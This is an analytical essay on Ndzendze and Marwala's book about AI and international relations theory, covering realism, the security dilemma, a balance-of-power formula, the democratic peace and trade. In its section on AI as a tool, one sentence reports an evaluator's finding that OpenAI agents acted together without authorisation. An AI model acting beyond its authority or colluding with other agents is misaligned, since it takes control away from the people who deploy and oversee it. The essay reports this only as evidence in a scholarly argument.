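# Bhaso Ndzendze on artificial intelligence and international relations theory

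## Who Ndzendze is and what the book asks

Bhaso Ndzendze is a South African scholar of international relations, the study of how states and other actors deal with one another across borders. He is a professor at the University of Johannesburg and writes mainly on trade, territorial disputes, Africa's relations with China and the politics of new technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*, Ndzendze and Marwala (2023) examine the main theories of world politics in turn, asking whether each still holds as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads.

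Ndzendze grew up in Umtata, in the Eastern Cape. He wrote his first book, *The Continent We Construct*, as a first-year student at the University of the Witwatersrand, according to the magazine *Leadership*. His doctoral dissertation there, finished in 2020, was on wars between East African states in the late twentieth century. At the University of Johannesburg, he was research director of the Centre for Africa-China Studies before becoming head of the Department of Politics and International Relations on 1 June 2021. At 25, he was the university's youngest head of department, according to its *UJ's Dr Bhaso Ndzendze named one of the youngest Political Science HODs*. In 2023 he became the humanities faculty's first vice-dean for internationalisation. The university's introduction to his June 2026 newspaper article, *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation*,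 gives his current posts as professor and Senior Director for Global Engagement.

He also leads the university's 4IR and Digital Policy Research Unit. "4IR" stands for "fourth industrial revolution", his and Marwala's usual name for the joint spread of AI, robotics, connected devices and related technologies. *Bhaso Ndzendze*, a profile by APRI, an African policy think tank where he is a non-resident fellow, lists among his books one on trade between China and South Africa and one on the BRICS group of emerging economies. It also lists *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies in International Relations* (2021), his earlier book with Marwala on particular uses of AI in world politics. The 2023 book turns to theory, though its chapter on liberalism cites the earlier book for both diagrams.

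Tshilidzi Marwala holds a doctorate in AI and engineering. As vice-chancellor, he headed the University of Johannesburg, where Ndzendze worked, when the 2021 book came out. Since March 2023 he has been rector of the United Nations University in Tokyo and an under-secretary-general of the UN, according to the United Nations' *Tshilidzi Marwala*. The two men sign every chapter jointly, but their references give some idea of what each contributed. They cite Marwala's *Rational Machines and Artificial Intelligence* for the claim that machines can decide more efficiently than people, and a newspaper article by Ndzendze for the claim that AI will make wars caused by bluffing rare.

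### International relations theory in outline

International relations (IR) theory is the set of general accounts scholars use to explain how states and other actors behave towards one another. In chapter 2, Ndzendze and Marwala describe war and trade as its two main preoccupations. Most of these accounts start from anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce agreements, not disorder. A person can go to court when a business partner breaks a contract, but a state whose neighbour breaks a treaty has to rely on its own strength, its allies, or the neighbour's interest in keeping its word next time.

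Realists conclude that states compete for power because nobody else guarantees their survival. Classical realists, among whom the authors count Thucydides, Machiavelli and Hobbes, found the root of the competition in human nature. Structural realists find it in anarchy itself, and chapter 4 sets out their reasoning as five assumptions:

- powerful states are the main, nearly exclusive actors;
- states have the military means to hurt one another;
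- no state can be certain of another's intentions;
- each state wants to survive;
- states act rationally.

Together, these produce fear and rivalry even where nobody wants a war. They also let the theorist treat every state as a black box, considering how strong it is but largely ignoring whether its government is elected.

Liberals agree that states are self-interested but think that trade, democracy and institutions can make them cooperate. They also think that companies, voters and international organisations influence what a state does, and that some of these act across borders independently. Hegemonic stability theory, the claim that a single dominant state makes the international order more peaceful and open to trade, draws on both realism and liberalism and has its own chapter.

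The remaining theories are newer and mostly critical of the first two. Dependency theorists argue that the world economy keeps poor countries at its periphery and preserves the advantages of rich ones. Postcolonial theorists ask how sovereign former colonies are. Feminists study how gender affects who holds power, and green theorists object that the other theories leave out the natural environment. Constructivists hold that people created anarchy, like much else in world politics, through shared ideas and could change it. The English School, which stands somewhat apart, treats states as members of a society with shared rules and institutions. Several of these schools grew out of the complaint that Western scholars had built general theories from Western experience, and the authors also criticize the field's neglect of Africa.

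Theorists also differ over the level of analysis, meaning where they look for causes. One historian may blame a war on an ambitious ruler, another on the domestic politics of the state that attacked, and a third on the distribution of power among the states of the region. These explanations lie at the levels of the individual, the state and the international system. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism, called the levels "images". Theorists would need a fourth level if something new in world politics fitted none of these three.

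### A new theory or amendments to the old ones

New theories of IR have tended to follow upheavals. In chapter 1 Ndzendze and Marwala trace the idea of the balance of power to the wars of early modern Europe, postcolonial theory to the waves of independence, constructivism to the late Cold War and green theory to ecological change. AI might be another such upheaval, so they ask whether its spread requires a new theory or whether scholars can explain it with existing ones. They call this "a question ultimately for the future", but they think the existing theories remain useful with some modifications.

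Chapters 4 to 9 cover realism, liberalism, hegemonic stability theory, dependency theory, the English School and, in a single chapter, constructivism, postcolonial theory, feminism and green theory. For each, the authors explain the theory's origins and assumptions, then consider AI and look for places where the assumptions no longer fit. Some chapters add data, such as correlations between military spending and the outbreak of war. The authors say they are not trying to determine which theory is best.

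The drawback of that restraint is that Chapter 1 names no result that would count as the failure of an old theory. A scholar who asks how to adapt each theory will nearly always find a way, so the conclusion that amendments are enough is more a judgement about usefulness than the outcome of a test.

Chapter 10 sets out that conclusion in seven findings. Scholars of every school have to work out what AI means for their theory. The traditional theories are better at predicting relations between states, while the newer ones explain more and are more useful to people trying to change policy within states and international organisations. Realists should count AI as part of a country's latent power, meaning the wealth, population and skills that its government can turn into military strength. Liberals have to revise what they say about democracy and trade as causes of peace, and acknowledge that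 democracies have restricted liberties to keep out the technology of authoritarian rivals. AI's harms differ by race, gender and level of industrial development. Conventional war becomes less likely, but conflicts last longer and their front lines become harder to see. Finally, scholars can gain by combining theories.

In chapter 2, the authors argue for combining theories. They say that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that anyone who studies only its effects on states will miss its effects on the climate, which are in turn connected to colonial history, gender and types of government. They take from the political scientists Jupille, Caporaso and Checkel a list of ways to bring theories together. A scholar can test theories against each other, let a stronger one absorb a weaker one, apply each to its own subject, or use them in sequence to explain successive stages of an event. The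 example in chapter 10 is closest to the third approach, with realists explaining imbalances of power between states and critical theorists explaining imbalances within them.

The proposal is sensible, and the authors follow it a little. They end the chapter on realism by admitting that realists struggle with a technology that corporations produce, and they then turn to liberalism for help. But they never work through a single case with one theory and then another. They also open chapter 10 by predicting that AI will lead the schools to debate more rather than build theory together, because the schools start from such different assumptions.

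### AI as a tool under human control

The theoretical chapters rest on a short passage in chapter 3, where the authors ask whether AI is itself a unit of analysis. It could be only a tool, a level of its own, or both in certain configurations. They decide that it is a tool because it depends on human control, which places it at the level of the individual and means it is not a fourth image "(at least yet)". They keep this position throughout the book.

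The authors deduce from AI's technical limits that it cannot take complete responsibility for governance, diplomacy or military affairs. AI systems of the early 2020s worked best in constrained settings, where past data resembled the future. A program that recognised faces well from the front could fail on the same faces in profile. Artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can reason across different problems as flexibly as a person, was still theoretical, and they report that experts thought it "decades or even centuries away".

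They give no source for the experts' forecast, but history supports them. In chapter 3 they describe how wrong earlier optimists were. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

The premise fits poorly with some of their other statements. In chapter 10 they write that machines can only execute what their operators instruct and program them to do. Yet in chapter 3 they define AI partly by its ability to learn and change its behaviour, describe robots that take on functions nobody programmed, and look for AI's influence wherever a system works without active human oversight. Such a machine may still be somebody's tool, but its owner cannot predict its behaviour from the instructions.

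Amelia Arsenault (2023), a doctoral student at Cornell University, raises a similar point in her *Review* of the book. She praises the authors for refusing to treat AI as if it were a person, and she agrees that the AI of the time had no agency of its own. But she objects that they neglect the question of what an international actor is. Other scholars had already argued that weapons and other systems that make decisions by themselves oblige the field to reconsider that question. The challenge is greatest for realists. If machines come to make decisions about war, classical realism's appeal to human nature explains less, and structural realism's claim that states are nearly the only actors also comes into doubt.

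They have a partial answer, though they do not spell it out. Structural realism treats the state as a black box, so it makes no difference to the theory whether a general, a committee or a program recommends an attack, as long as the state acts as one and pursues its survival. This answer does not help classical realism. It also fails if AI systems act in ways that no government or company has chosen. By writing "at least yet", they concede that this could happen, but they do not say what realists should do then.

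The forecast has held up badly. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the more cautious researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. Even Erdil's date falls less than twenty years after the book appeared. These forecasts may turn out as wrong as Simon's, but a theorist can no longer leave the matter to a later century.

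Evidence also contradicts the claim that machines only execute instructions. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents had acted together without authorisation. This finding alone does not make AI a fourth level of analysis. For AI to qualify, systems would have to pursue their own ends over time, and governments would have to take them into account as they do other states or very large firms. A company whose software exceeds its orders still has a home government that can hold it responsible. The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, that AI is a tool its owners do not always control.

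If even the weaker version failed, some of the later conclusions would need more revision than others. The realist chapter would need the most, because the authors count AI there as a national asset (they offer a formula for comparing rivals), and an asset that does not reliably obey its owner adds less to the owner's power. They hope AI will prevent wars by showing each side how strong the other is, but this assumes that human leaders will still weigh the information and decide. Their amendment to the democratic peace thesis (the claim that democracies hardly ever go to war with one another) would not go far enough. They worry that fabricated media will stop voters from holding leaders to account, but voters would have a harder problem if no leader had made the decision. The chapters on dependency and the critical theories would need less revision, since they mostly concern who owns the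 technology and who bears its burdens. But the authors also see an opening for poorer countries in the coming decade, and faster progress in AI might shorten it.

### The reviewers' verdicts

Arsenault thinks the authors show that IR scholars must take AI seriously, and calls their advice to combine theories a pragmatic way forward. She finds nothing incorrect or misleading in the book. But she complains that it "only scratches the surface," mentioning central ideas in passing and leaving out much of the existing debate. She expects it to be most useful to scholars who are new to the politics of AI or are starting a project on emerging technology.

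Maksim Nikulin (2024), in his *Book Review* for a Russian journal of international relations, credits the authors with an original view of the subject but thinks they treat the theories unequally, giving realism far more attention than the critical theories. The book does give realism about seventeen pages, while constructivism, postcolonial theory, feminism and green theory share fifteen. Nikulin also suspects the authors of somewhat overestimating AI's influence on world politics, since not every technological breakthrough has had serious effects there and AI was only at the start of its development. Arsenault, by contrast, wanted the authors to take the prospect of more autonomous machines more seriously, and the events of 2026 support her on that point.

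## AI, the balance of power and the risk of war

Realists study AI because it may change the relative power of states. In chapters 4 and 6, Ndzendze and Marwala propose a way to measure that change and ask whether it makes war between the great powers more likely.

### The AI security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe, and they respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut those countries off from their colonies.

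Ndzendze and Marwala find an AI version of the security dilemma in three official documents. In its 2017 AI plan, China admits to weaknesses in basic theory and high-end chips. In a 2019 decree, Russia describes itself as having considerable potential but not yet being among the leading countries. In the United States, a commission of technologists, executives, academics and security professionals wrote in 2021 that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Each state thinks it is behind, which Ndzendze and Marwala call "the AI security dilemma in practice". They consider the threat moderate so far, because all three states have nuclear weapons and none of the documents directly expresses fear for the state's survival.

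A security dilemma requires more than a fear of falling behind, which two companies competing for the same market also have. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article on Jervis's work, says the dilemma arises between states that have compatible goals but end up competing anyway. To show one here, the authors would need evidence that each government mainly wants to be safe and that its precautions alarm the others. The passages they quote are mostly about getting ahead. Russia wants to enter the group of world leaders, and the US commission wants to "win the broader technology competition". The commission does feel threatened by Russia and China, but because of their cyberattacks and disinformation, not their defensive measures. This evidence shows that the three states are rivals, but it doesn't establish a security dilemma.

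A better argument for the security dilemma rests on the technology itself. In Jervis's account, the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A program that finds flaws in software helps a defender repair them and an attacker exploit them, so a rival learns little about its owner's intentions from the program alone. The authors come close to this point at the end of chapter 4, where they write that realists will have to redefine "defensive" and "offensive" for the age of AI.

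In a footnote to chapter 6 they also call the security dilemma "a classic example of the prisoner's dilemma". They reason that neither state knows what the other intends, so preparing for war can cause it. Jervis compares the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each would rather eat stag than rabbit, but he will chase a rabbit if he expects another hunter to do so. The table shows how a state would rank the possible outcomes of an arms race in each of these games and in chicken, a third game that matters for deterrence.

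| A state's ranking | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Neither arms | It alone arms | It alone arms |
| Second | It alone arms | Neither arms | Neither arms |
| Third | Both arm | Both arm | Its rival alone arms |
| Worst | Its rival alone arms | Its rival alone arms | Both arm |

The authors' reason fits the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a state does best by arming whatever its rival intends, so it gains nothing by learning the rival's intentions. In a stag hunt, the state's best choice depends on those intentions. The label is still defensible, because Jervis models the security dilemma with both games, provided that the prisoner's dilemma is played repeatedly.

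If the AI powers are in a stag hunt, inspections and reassurance might be enough to stop a race that none of them wants, but in a prisoner's dilemma governments would also have to reduce what a state gains by racing alone. The three documents point towards the prisoner's dilemma, since each government also wants a stronger position in AI for economic reasons. But such documents can leave out the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum that discusses what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, but never mentions the possibility that neither would. None of the passages in chapter 4 mentions mutual restraint either, so they don't show how the three governments would rank it.

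Ndzendze and Marwala also wonder about the motives behind the American document. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. In his farewell address, President Eisenhower warned of a "military-industrial complex" of arms manufacturers with influence over the government. Ndzendze and Marwala suspect an "AI-military-industrial complex" when executives and academics say that the United States is not keeping up. Offensive realists, who think a state should gain as much power as it can, would find it normal for a leading state to try to extend its lead, but others might think the government is controlled by its industry.

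The suspicion is reasonable, but the authors do not show who stood to gain from the commission's advice. They also base it on the claim that the United States led on every major measure, which contradicts their own chapter 3. There they report that China had overtaken the United States in AI patent applications by 2017, and that 38 of the top 50 corporate filers in one ranking were Chinese and 12 were American. If the suspicion is correct, restraint is harder, because, as Jervis notes, even states content with the status quo struggle to cooperate when a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive for their own sake.

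### A formula for the AI balance of power

The balance of power is the distribution of capabilities among rival states. Realists usually measure it by counting things such as aircraft carriers, armoured divisions and nuclear weapons. Ndzendze and Marwala propose a formula for AI to set beside these counts, which in simpler notation is:

AI balance of power = I + P + X − R

- I is the country's average innovation score over a period, from an index such as the World Economic Forum's.
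- P is the number of AI patents with industrial and military uses that belong to that country alone and that it has put to use in the past ten years.
- X is the share of technology in its exports, taking account of the change since the previous year.
- R is the rival's total on the same three measures.

In their example, a country scores 7 for innovation, 20 for patents and 50 for exports, and its rival's total is 60. The result is (7 + 20 + 50) − 60 = 17, and they conclude that the country leads by 17. Just before the example, however, they say a positive score means that the country "is currently lagging behind the rival state". The example is right, because the equation subtracts the rival's total from the country's. The mistake probably comes from an earlier sentence in which they subtract the country's figures from the rival's.

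More seriously, the 17 has no unit, because the formula adds a score, a count and a percentage.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation score (1 to 7) | 6 | 3 |
| AI patents | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Technology exports (% of all exports) | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 2,036 | 2,513 |

Country A has twice the innovation score and three times the export share, yet it trails by 477 points because it has fewer patents. If the analyst counts patents in thousands, the totals become 38 and 15.5, and A leads by 22.5, though neither country has changed. Real patent counts would also outweigh the other terms, since chapter 3 reports 16,000 Chinese filings in image processing alone.

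An analyst could avoid this by first converting each measure into a share of the two countries' combined total. Country A would then have 67% of the innovation score, 44% of the patents and 75% of the exports, for an average of 62%. The analyst would still have to decide whether to weight the three measures equally.

Patents are also a poor measure. Arsenault agrees with the authors that domestic industry matters for access to new technology, but objects that not all AI patents are equal, since they can cover very different purposes and capabilities. Algorithms are invisible, unlike conventional weapons, which are material and mostly countable. In Chapter 3, the authors report that about 90% of machine learning patent applications succeed, which they take as a sign of lower standards, and that China's government may be accepting as many AI patents as possible to get ahead. This strengthens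 Arsenault's objection, because a country could raise its score by approving weak patents.

The formula also omits funding for AI research and the number of AI engineers relative to the population, although the authors recommend measuring both just before they introduce it. They prefer to count outputs. By 2026, comparisons of the United States and China concentrated on an input, the computing power each country can use, and an output, the performance of its best models. The formula includes neither. Performance is a better guide than patents to what a rival's AI can do, which is what a general wants to know. Computing power limits how large a model a country can train and how many copies it can run. Neither measure provides much information about secret military systems, but both would be an improvement on patents and exports.

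### Hegemonic stability and a shrinking lead

Chapter 6 turns from measuring power to predicting war. Hegemonic stability theorists claim that a dominant state keeps the peace, which implies that war becomes more likely when that state declines. The chapter cites the political scientist George Modelski, who divided history since 1494 into five periods of dominance, by Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain (twice) and the United States. In his account, each period begins after a global war. A dominant state in decline may decide to fight while it can still win, and a rising state may decide that it is ready to challenge the dominant one.

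Ndzendze and Marwala restate the theory for AI. In their version, the state with the most advanced military AI makes conflict less likely in its region and sphere of influence as long as its relative economic size holds steady or grows. War becomes more likely when its advantage in military AI spending shrinks considerably. Two graphs illustrate the old and new versions, with wars expected at three points where the gap narrows. The captions call the graphs correlations, but the values are hypothetical, so the graphs illustrate the theory's predictions and are not evidence for it.

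The evidence in the chapter is thin. The authors cite a historical study that links Britain's decline to the outbreak of wars, which supports the older theory. For the AI version, they point out that Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, and that a trade war with the United States followed. But this example involves a trade dispute rather than armed conflict, and venture funding rather than military spending. At different points, they measure the leader's advantage by economic size, military AI spending, total military spending and venture funding. Testing the theory would require choosing one of these measures beforehand.

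The same chapter also contains a claim that suggests the opposite. The authors cite Marwala and Lagazio's *Militarized Conflict Modeling Using Computational Intelligence* (2011) for the finding that two equally militarised countries are less likely to fight if both know they are equal. This is close to an old realist argument, explained in the teaching text *The Balance of Power and War*, that if one state is far stronger than the rest, nobody can stop it from imposing its will. On that view, war should become less likely as China catches up.

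Earlier papers on the model do not support this reading. Marwala, Lagazio and Tettey (2007), in *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes*, trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict when a dispute would begin between two states. It used seven facts about each pair:

- whether they were allies;
- whether they shared a border;
- whether either was a major power;
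- the distance between their capitals;
- how democratic the less democratic one was;
- how much the less dependent one relied on their trade;
- the ratio of the stronger state's power to the weaker one's.

They found that a relatively equal power ratio raised the risk of a dispute by increasing the effect of weak trade ties and a lack of democracy. The network's inputs did not include whether the states knew they were equal, and it predicted only threats and uses of force short of war. The idea that *known* equality keeps the peace must therefore have another basis, perhaps the argument that states fight when they disagree about who would win.

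The network's accuracy is another reason for caution. The researchers tested it on 392 cases from 1946 to 1992 in which a dispute began and 26,345 from the same period in which none did. It correctly classified 286 of the disputes, or 73%, and 74% of the peaceful cases. Because peaceful cases were so much more common, it also raised 6,851 false alarms, so only 4% of its warnings were correct. Marwala writes in *Can Deep Learning Predict War, and Should It?* that the focus is now on how to use and regulate such predictions, but this model would first have to become more accurate.

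Marwala and colleagues then looked for changes that would have turned the 286 disputes into peace. Changing the power ratio alone was enough in every case, though Marwala (2017) gives the figure as 99% in *Rational Choice and Artificial Intelligence*. These results describe the network's output, and nobody can know whether the same changes would have prevented the actual disputes. In *Modeling and Controlling Interstate Conflict*, a paper written with Monica Lagazio, Marwala (2007) recommends that countries increase their capability, including by spending more on their armed forces. This advice is ambiguous, because the ratio rises if the stronger state follows it, but if the weaker one does, the two move towards the equality that the network associates with disputes.

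Both claims in chapter 6 could be true if war is more likely while the two sides are becoming equal than once they are equal. While the gap is closing, the stronger side may fear a worse position later, and the two may disagree about who would win. Once both know they are equal, neither can expect an easy victory. The model cannot confirm this explanation, because it includes the previous year's power ratio but not whether the gap is closing. The explanation also requires each side to know how strong the other's AI is. They cannot learn this from the authors' formula, and Arsenault's point about invisible software suggests that no simple count would be enough.

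*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports no consensus among researchers on whether equal power or dominance by one state is more likely to set off disputes. The statistical results in *Gravitating toward War* suggest that unequal pairs of states fight less, but also that power itself makes states fight more. If so, a leading state that arms to restore its advantage may end up no safer.

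### Military spending and private firms

Ndzendze and Marwala suggest using total military spending as a proxy for spending on military AI. They reason that fully autonomous weapons are still far off and that nuclear stockpiles have tended to grow along with military budgets. Figures at the end of the same chapter count against the idea. The US Defense Department planned to spend $4 billion on AI research in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.5% of its budget, so even doubling that sum would barely have changed its total spending.

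The authors compare the $4 billion with the $54 billion that Google, Apple, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon spent on research. The comparison is uneven because the larger figure covers all of the companies' research, not just AI. But the six companies would have matched the Pentagon if a little over 7% of that spending had gone to AI. Government budgets gave some idea of nuclear arsenals because governments paid for the weapons and owned them, whereas much of the AI that could matter in a war belongs to companies and does not appear in any military budget.

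A government may not be able to use all of this. Neoclassical realists, on whom chapter 4 draws, add domestic politics to the structural theory and distinguish a country's latent power from the power its government can readily use. In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a US government programme that was to use its software to analyse drone footage. According to chapter 3, China's government has worked efficiently with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to turn them towards AI. Two countries with equally capable companies could therefore differ considerably in military strength, and neither the spending proxy nor the formula would reflect the difference. The authors recognise part of this problem and end chapter 6 by asking where the theory should place actors other than states.

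### Information warfare and nuclear deterrence

In chapter 4, Ndzendze and Marwala compare information warfare, meaning attacks on an enemy's information, communications and beliefs, to mutually assured destruction. Under the latter, neither of two nuclear powers attacks because each could still destroy the other after being struck first. They see a similar logic in information warfare, where writers already speak of "first strikes" and attacks, like nuclear ones, can hit both civilian and military targets.

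This kind of deterrence works only if the victim knows who attacked it and has enough weapons left to retaliate. The attacker must also know this in advance and expect to lose more than it could gain. The situation then resembles the game of chicken, in which open conflict is the worst outcome for both sides. Jervis explains that each side tries to convince the other that it will stand firm.

Information attacks rarely meet these conditions. A missile launch usually reveals where it came from, but a hacker can work through computers in other countries, and investigators may need weeks to trace the attack. Arsenault mentions a similar difficulty with autonomous weapons. A government can test a nuclear bomb to show that it has one, but it cannot easily show a rival its best cyberweapon, because the rival would then repair the flaw the weapon exploits. The US commission that the authors quote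 complained of continuing cyberattacks and disinformation by Russia and China, so whatever prevented nuclear war between these states did not prevent such attacks.

A deeper difficulty is that an information attack, as the authors themselves describe it, may aim to disable a rival's communications so thoroughly that it cannot counterattack. Mutually assured destruction keeps the peace only because neither side can prevent the other from retaliating. A weapon that can do so gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. Matt Bishop and Emily Goldman, specialists the authors quote, describe a strong temptation to use such weapons before a conventional war begins.

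The analogy partly holds, because a government might answer a devastating cyberattack with missiles, and fear of that could restrain attackers. But the missiles would then be the deterrent, and information warfare could make them less reliable. Jervis argues that a state that can survive a surprise attack need not react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. A nuclear power that expects to lose its communications in the first minutes of a war cannot wait as calmly, and it might mistake an ordinary computer failure for the start of an attack.

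## AI, democracy, trade and diplomacy

Liberals give two main reasons why rival states might stay at peace even when the balance of power shifts. Democracies hardly ever fight one another, and countries that trade heavily lose a lot by going to war. In chapter 5, Ndzendze and Marwala argue that AI weakens both restraints.

### The democratic peace

Scholars explain the democratic peace in two ways. On the monadic account, democracies are more peaceful towards everyone, because a leader who wants a war has to persuade a legislature, wait out slow procedures and face the voters afterwards. On the dyadic account, democracies are as ready to fight as other states, but not against each other. They trust one another to bargain and keep agreements, and their leaders struggle to rouse the public against another elected government. Leaders can more easily rouse the public against a dictatorship, since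 they can portray it as already at war with its own people.

Ndzendze and Marwala think AI does the most damage to the monadic account. In their diagram, the information available to citizens shapes public opinion, which makes the government reconsider its policy, and the outcome is either war or diplomacy. Deepfakes and foreign information warfare corrupt that information, so citizens no longer know what is real. They also point to drones and other machines that replace soldiers, since a government has less need of its citizens' consent when it sends few of them into battle.

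Their precedent for manipulated information is the Bush administration's claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which it used to justify war to the public and to Congress. The administration did this without AI, but AI makes it easier to forge evidence and easier for foreign governments to reach voters. Those governments would not always push towards war. A government that feared an attack would rather give the other country's voters reasons to oppose it. The diagram leads to both outcomes, and the authors give no reason to expect one more than the other. Their argument supports the narrower conclusion that AI makes public opinion a less reliable restraint on war.

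Voters also judge a war once it is under way, and a government finds it harder to hide deaths than to distort intelligence. Replacing soldiers matters more at this stage, because voters have fewer deaths to punish the government for when machines do most of the fighting. But the authors report in chapter 6 that the robots of the time gave soldiers more responsibilities. Even a government with a robotic army would have to pay for it and expect the enemy to strike back at its cities.

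The damage to the monadic account may not matter much, since the account already struggled to explain why democracies regularly go to war with other kinds of state, as the authors note. The dyadic account fits that record, and it doesn't depend on who does the fighting. The authors worry, though, that algorithms that divide voters may help populists win office, and that populist governments may not share the principles that make democracies trust each other. They leave this open. To settle it, a researcher would have to test whether elected populists get into more disputes with democracies than other elected leaders do.

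### Has AI reduced the number of democracies?

The chapter also makes the broader claim that AI and democracy "appear to be having a negative correlation". The authors write that as AI spread, fewer countries qualified as free. They rely on Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties and rates each one Free, Partly Free or Not Free. They do not calculate a correlation, and they misread the figures. Freedom House had reported fifteen years in which more countries' scores fell than rose, but the authors took this to mean that the number of Free countries had fallen for fifteen years.

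That number has not fallen. According to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), 88 countries were Free in 2025, against 87 in 2005. The share of the world's people living in Free countries fell from 46% to 21%, mostly because Freedom House moved India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population, from Free to Partly Free in 2020. For the democratic peace, the number of Free countries matters more than the number of people living in them. The theory expects peace between 3,741 pairs of countries when 87 are Free, and between 3,828 pairs when 88 are.

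The timing of the decline in democracy also fits poorly with the authors' argument. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) records 83 countries improving and 53 declining in 2005, but in every year since, more countries have declined than improved. In chapter 3 the authors say that deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, came to dominate the field from 2010. AI of that kind cannot have started the decline, though it could have prolonged it. An average of 59 countries a year declined and 41 improved from 2006 to 2010, compared with 61 and 35 from 2011 to 2025. The balance worsened a little, but the later period also included a pandemic and a wave of coups.

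Freedom House attributes the largest losses of the past twenty years to armed conflict, coups, the erosion of democratic institutions and repression by autocrats. Mali, which had three coups, lost 53 points, more than any other country. Freedom House does not list technology among these causes, although technology can help autocrats with repression, and media freedom and personal expression were among the rights that suffered most. Comparing countries does not support the authors' argument either. Finland, Norway and Sweden are among the ten countries that score highest for technology in their chapter 7, and all three are at or near the top of Freedom House's table. Wealth and stable institutions probably explain much of this pattern, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple negative correlation.

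Arsenault calls the correlation plausible but complains that the authors never identify a mechanism, which she finds odd given how much other scholars have written on AI in repression, surveillance and disinformation. Her criticism is a little too strong, since the chapter mentions surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic and governments that use bots to divide protesters, and its diagram of manipulated information is a mechanism of sorts. But the diagram explains how voters lose control over a decision about war rather than how a country stops being a democracy.

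Marwala and Ndzendze (2021) had given a better answer in a newspaper article that March, *AI and emerging technologies are powerful tools*. They wrote that technology had played at least a "complementary role" in democracy's decline, even if it had not caused it directly. The book repeats the sentence about the correlation but drops this qualification. They also discuss causes more fully in the article, arguing that citizens who know the state may be watching them become more passive, and that automation weakens the working and middle classes and drives some of them towards anti-democratic politicians. The article opens with a case that predates modern AI, apartheid South Africa's use of Polaroid's photographic products to make the passbooks it forced on Africans.

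Marwala and Ndzendze also wrote in the article that leaders used to fear coups and now feared protesters with mobile phones. That claim has held up less well, as nine African countries had coups between 2019 and the end of 2025. Protest has had mixed results. The book cites the 2019 movements in Bolivia and Hong Kong, both organised through social media, as proof that the public is not complacent. Bolivia became a Free country in 2025 after a peaceful transfer of power, while Hong Kong is among the places where freedom has declined most since 2005. Protesters in both places had the same tools, so the difference probably lies in who controlled the police and the courts.

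Arsenault also objects that the authors expect democracies and autocracies to approach AI differently but do not specify how. According to their table on the subject, democracies benefit from open, collaborative and usually meritocratic societies, but regulation holds them back. Autocracies have weak privacy rules that give developers more data, but hierarchy holds them back. Hybrid regimes combine the advantages of both but are unpredictable places to work. The table covers how well each kind of state develops AI, whereas Arsenault was asking how each would use it, because that could decide whether what she calls "digital authoritarianism" spreads.

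### Trade and the cost of war

The argument about trade starts from Montesquieu, who wrote in 1748 that peace is the natural effect of trade because buyer and seller need each other. Ndzendze and Marwala reason from there in four steps:

- AI makes advanced automation in manufacturing possible.
- Automation disrupts the supply chains that spread production over many countries.
- Countries then depend less on one another.
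- A war costs them less, because they have less trade to lose.

In an invented example, a government values a disputed territory at 6, expects to spend 3 on fighting and would lose trade worth 5. War would leave it with 6 − 3 − 5 = −2, so it keeps the peace. If automation has reduced the trade at stake to 2, the result is 6 − 3 − 2 = +1, and the government gains from war. Autonomous weapons, which the authors include in the same diagram, would increase that gain if they made fighting cheaper. The authors expect the danger to be greatest among states that automation leaves behind.

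Each step needs evidence, and the chapter offers its conclusion as a hypothesis. The last step has some support from the neural network that Marwala and colleagues trained on past disputes, which also associated weak trade ties with a higher risk of conflict. But the political scientists Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, whom the chapter cites, doubt that the prospect of losing trade is enough to prevent large conflicts. In their view, economic ties keep the peace mainly because they let a government show its resolve by doing something costly short of war, such as breaking off business with a rival. If they are right, a loss of trade would still be dangerous, because governments would have fewer ways to show resolve before fighting began.

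The middle steps are weaker, and a study in the authors' first chapter is evidence against them. In 2018 the economists Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu examined what happened when eBay introduced an AI translation system. Exports through the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17.5%. Exports did not rise similarly to places the change did not affect, such as Brazil and the European Union, so the translation probably caused the increase. The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* similarly projects that AI could raise world trade by more than a third by 2040.

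More trade does not necessarily make countries more dependent on each other. A shopper in Mexico who loses access to American sellers on eBay can usually buy something else, whereas a car factory that loses its only supplier of a component has to stop. The hypothesis is about dependence like the factory's. Automation could shorten factories' supply chains while translation multiplies small purchases. Total trade could then rise even as the economic cost of war fell. The WTO's figure is also a projection, and new barriers between governments could prevent much of the growth. A researcher testing the hypothesis would need to measure how hard it would be for each country to replace what it buys from a rival.

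The authors add that AI could help a government loosen a rival's alliance by predicting what the ally's people want to buy and supplying it. This idea runs counter to the rest of the argument because it works by creating dependence. In chapter 10 they hope that countries will build new ties through "AI integration", meaning open-source software and research across borders.

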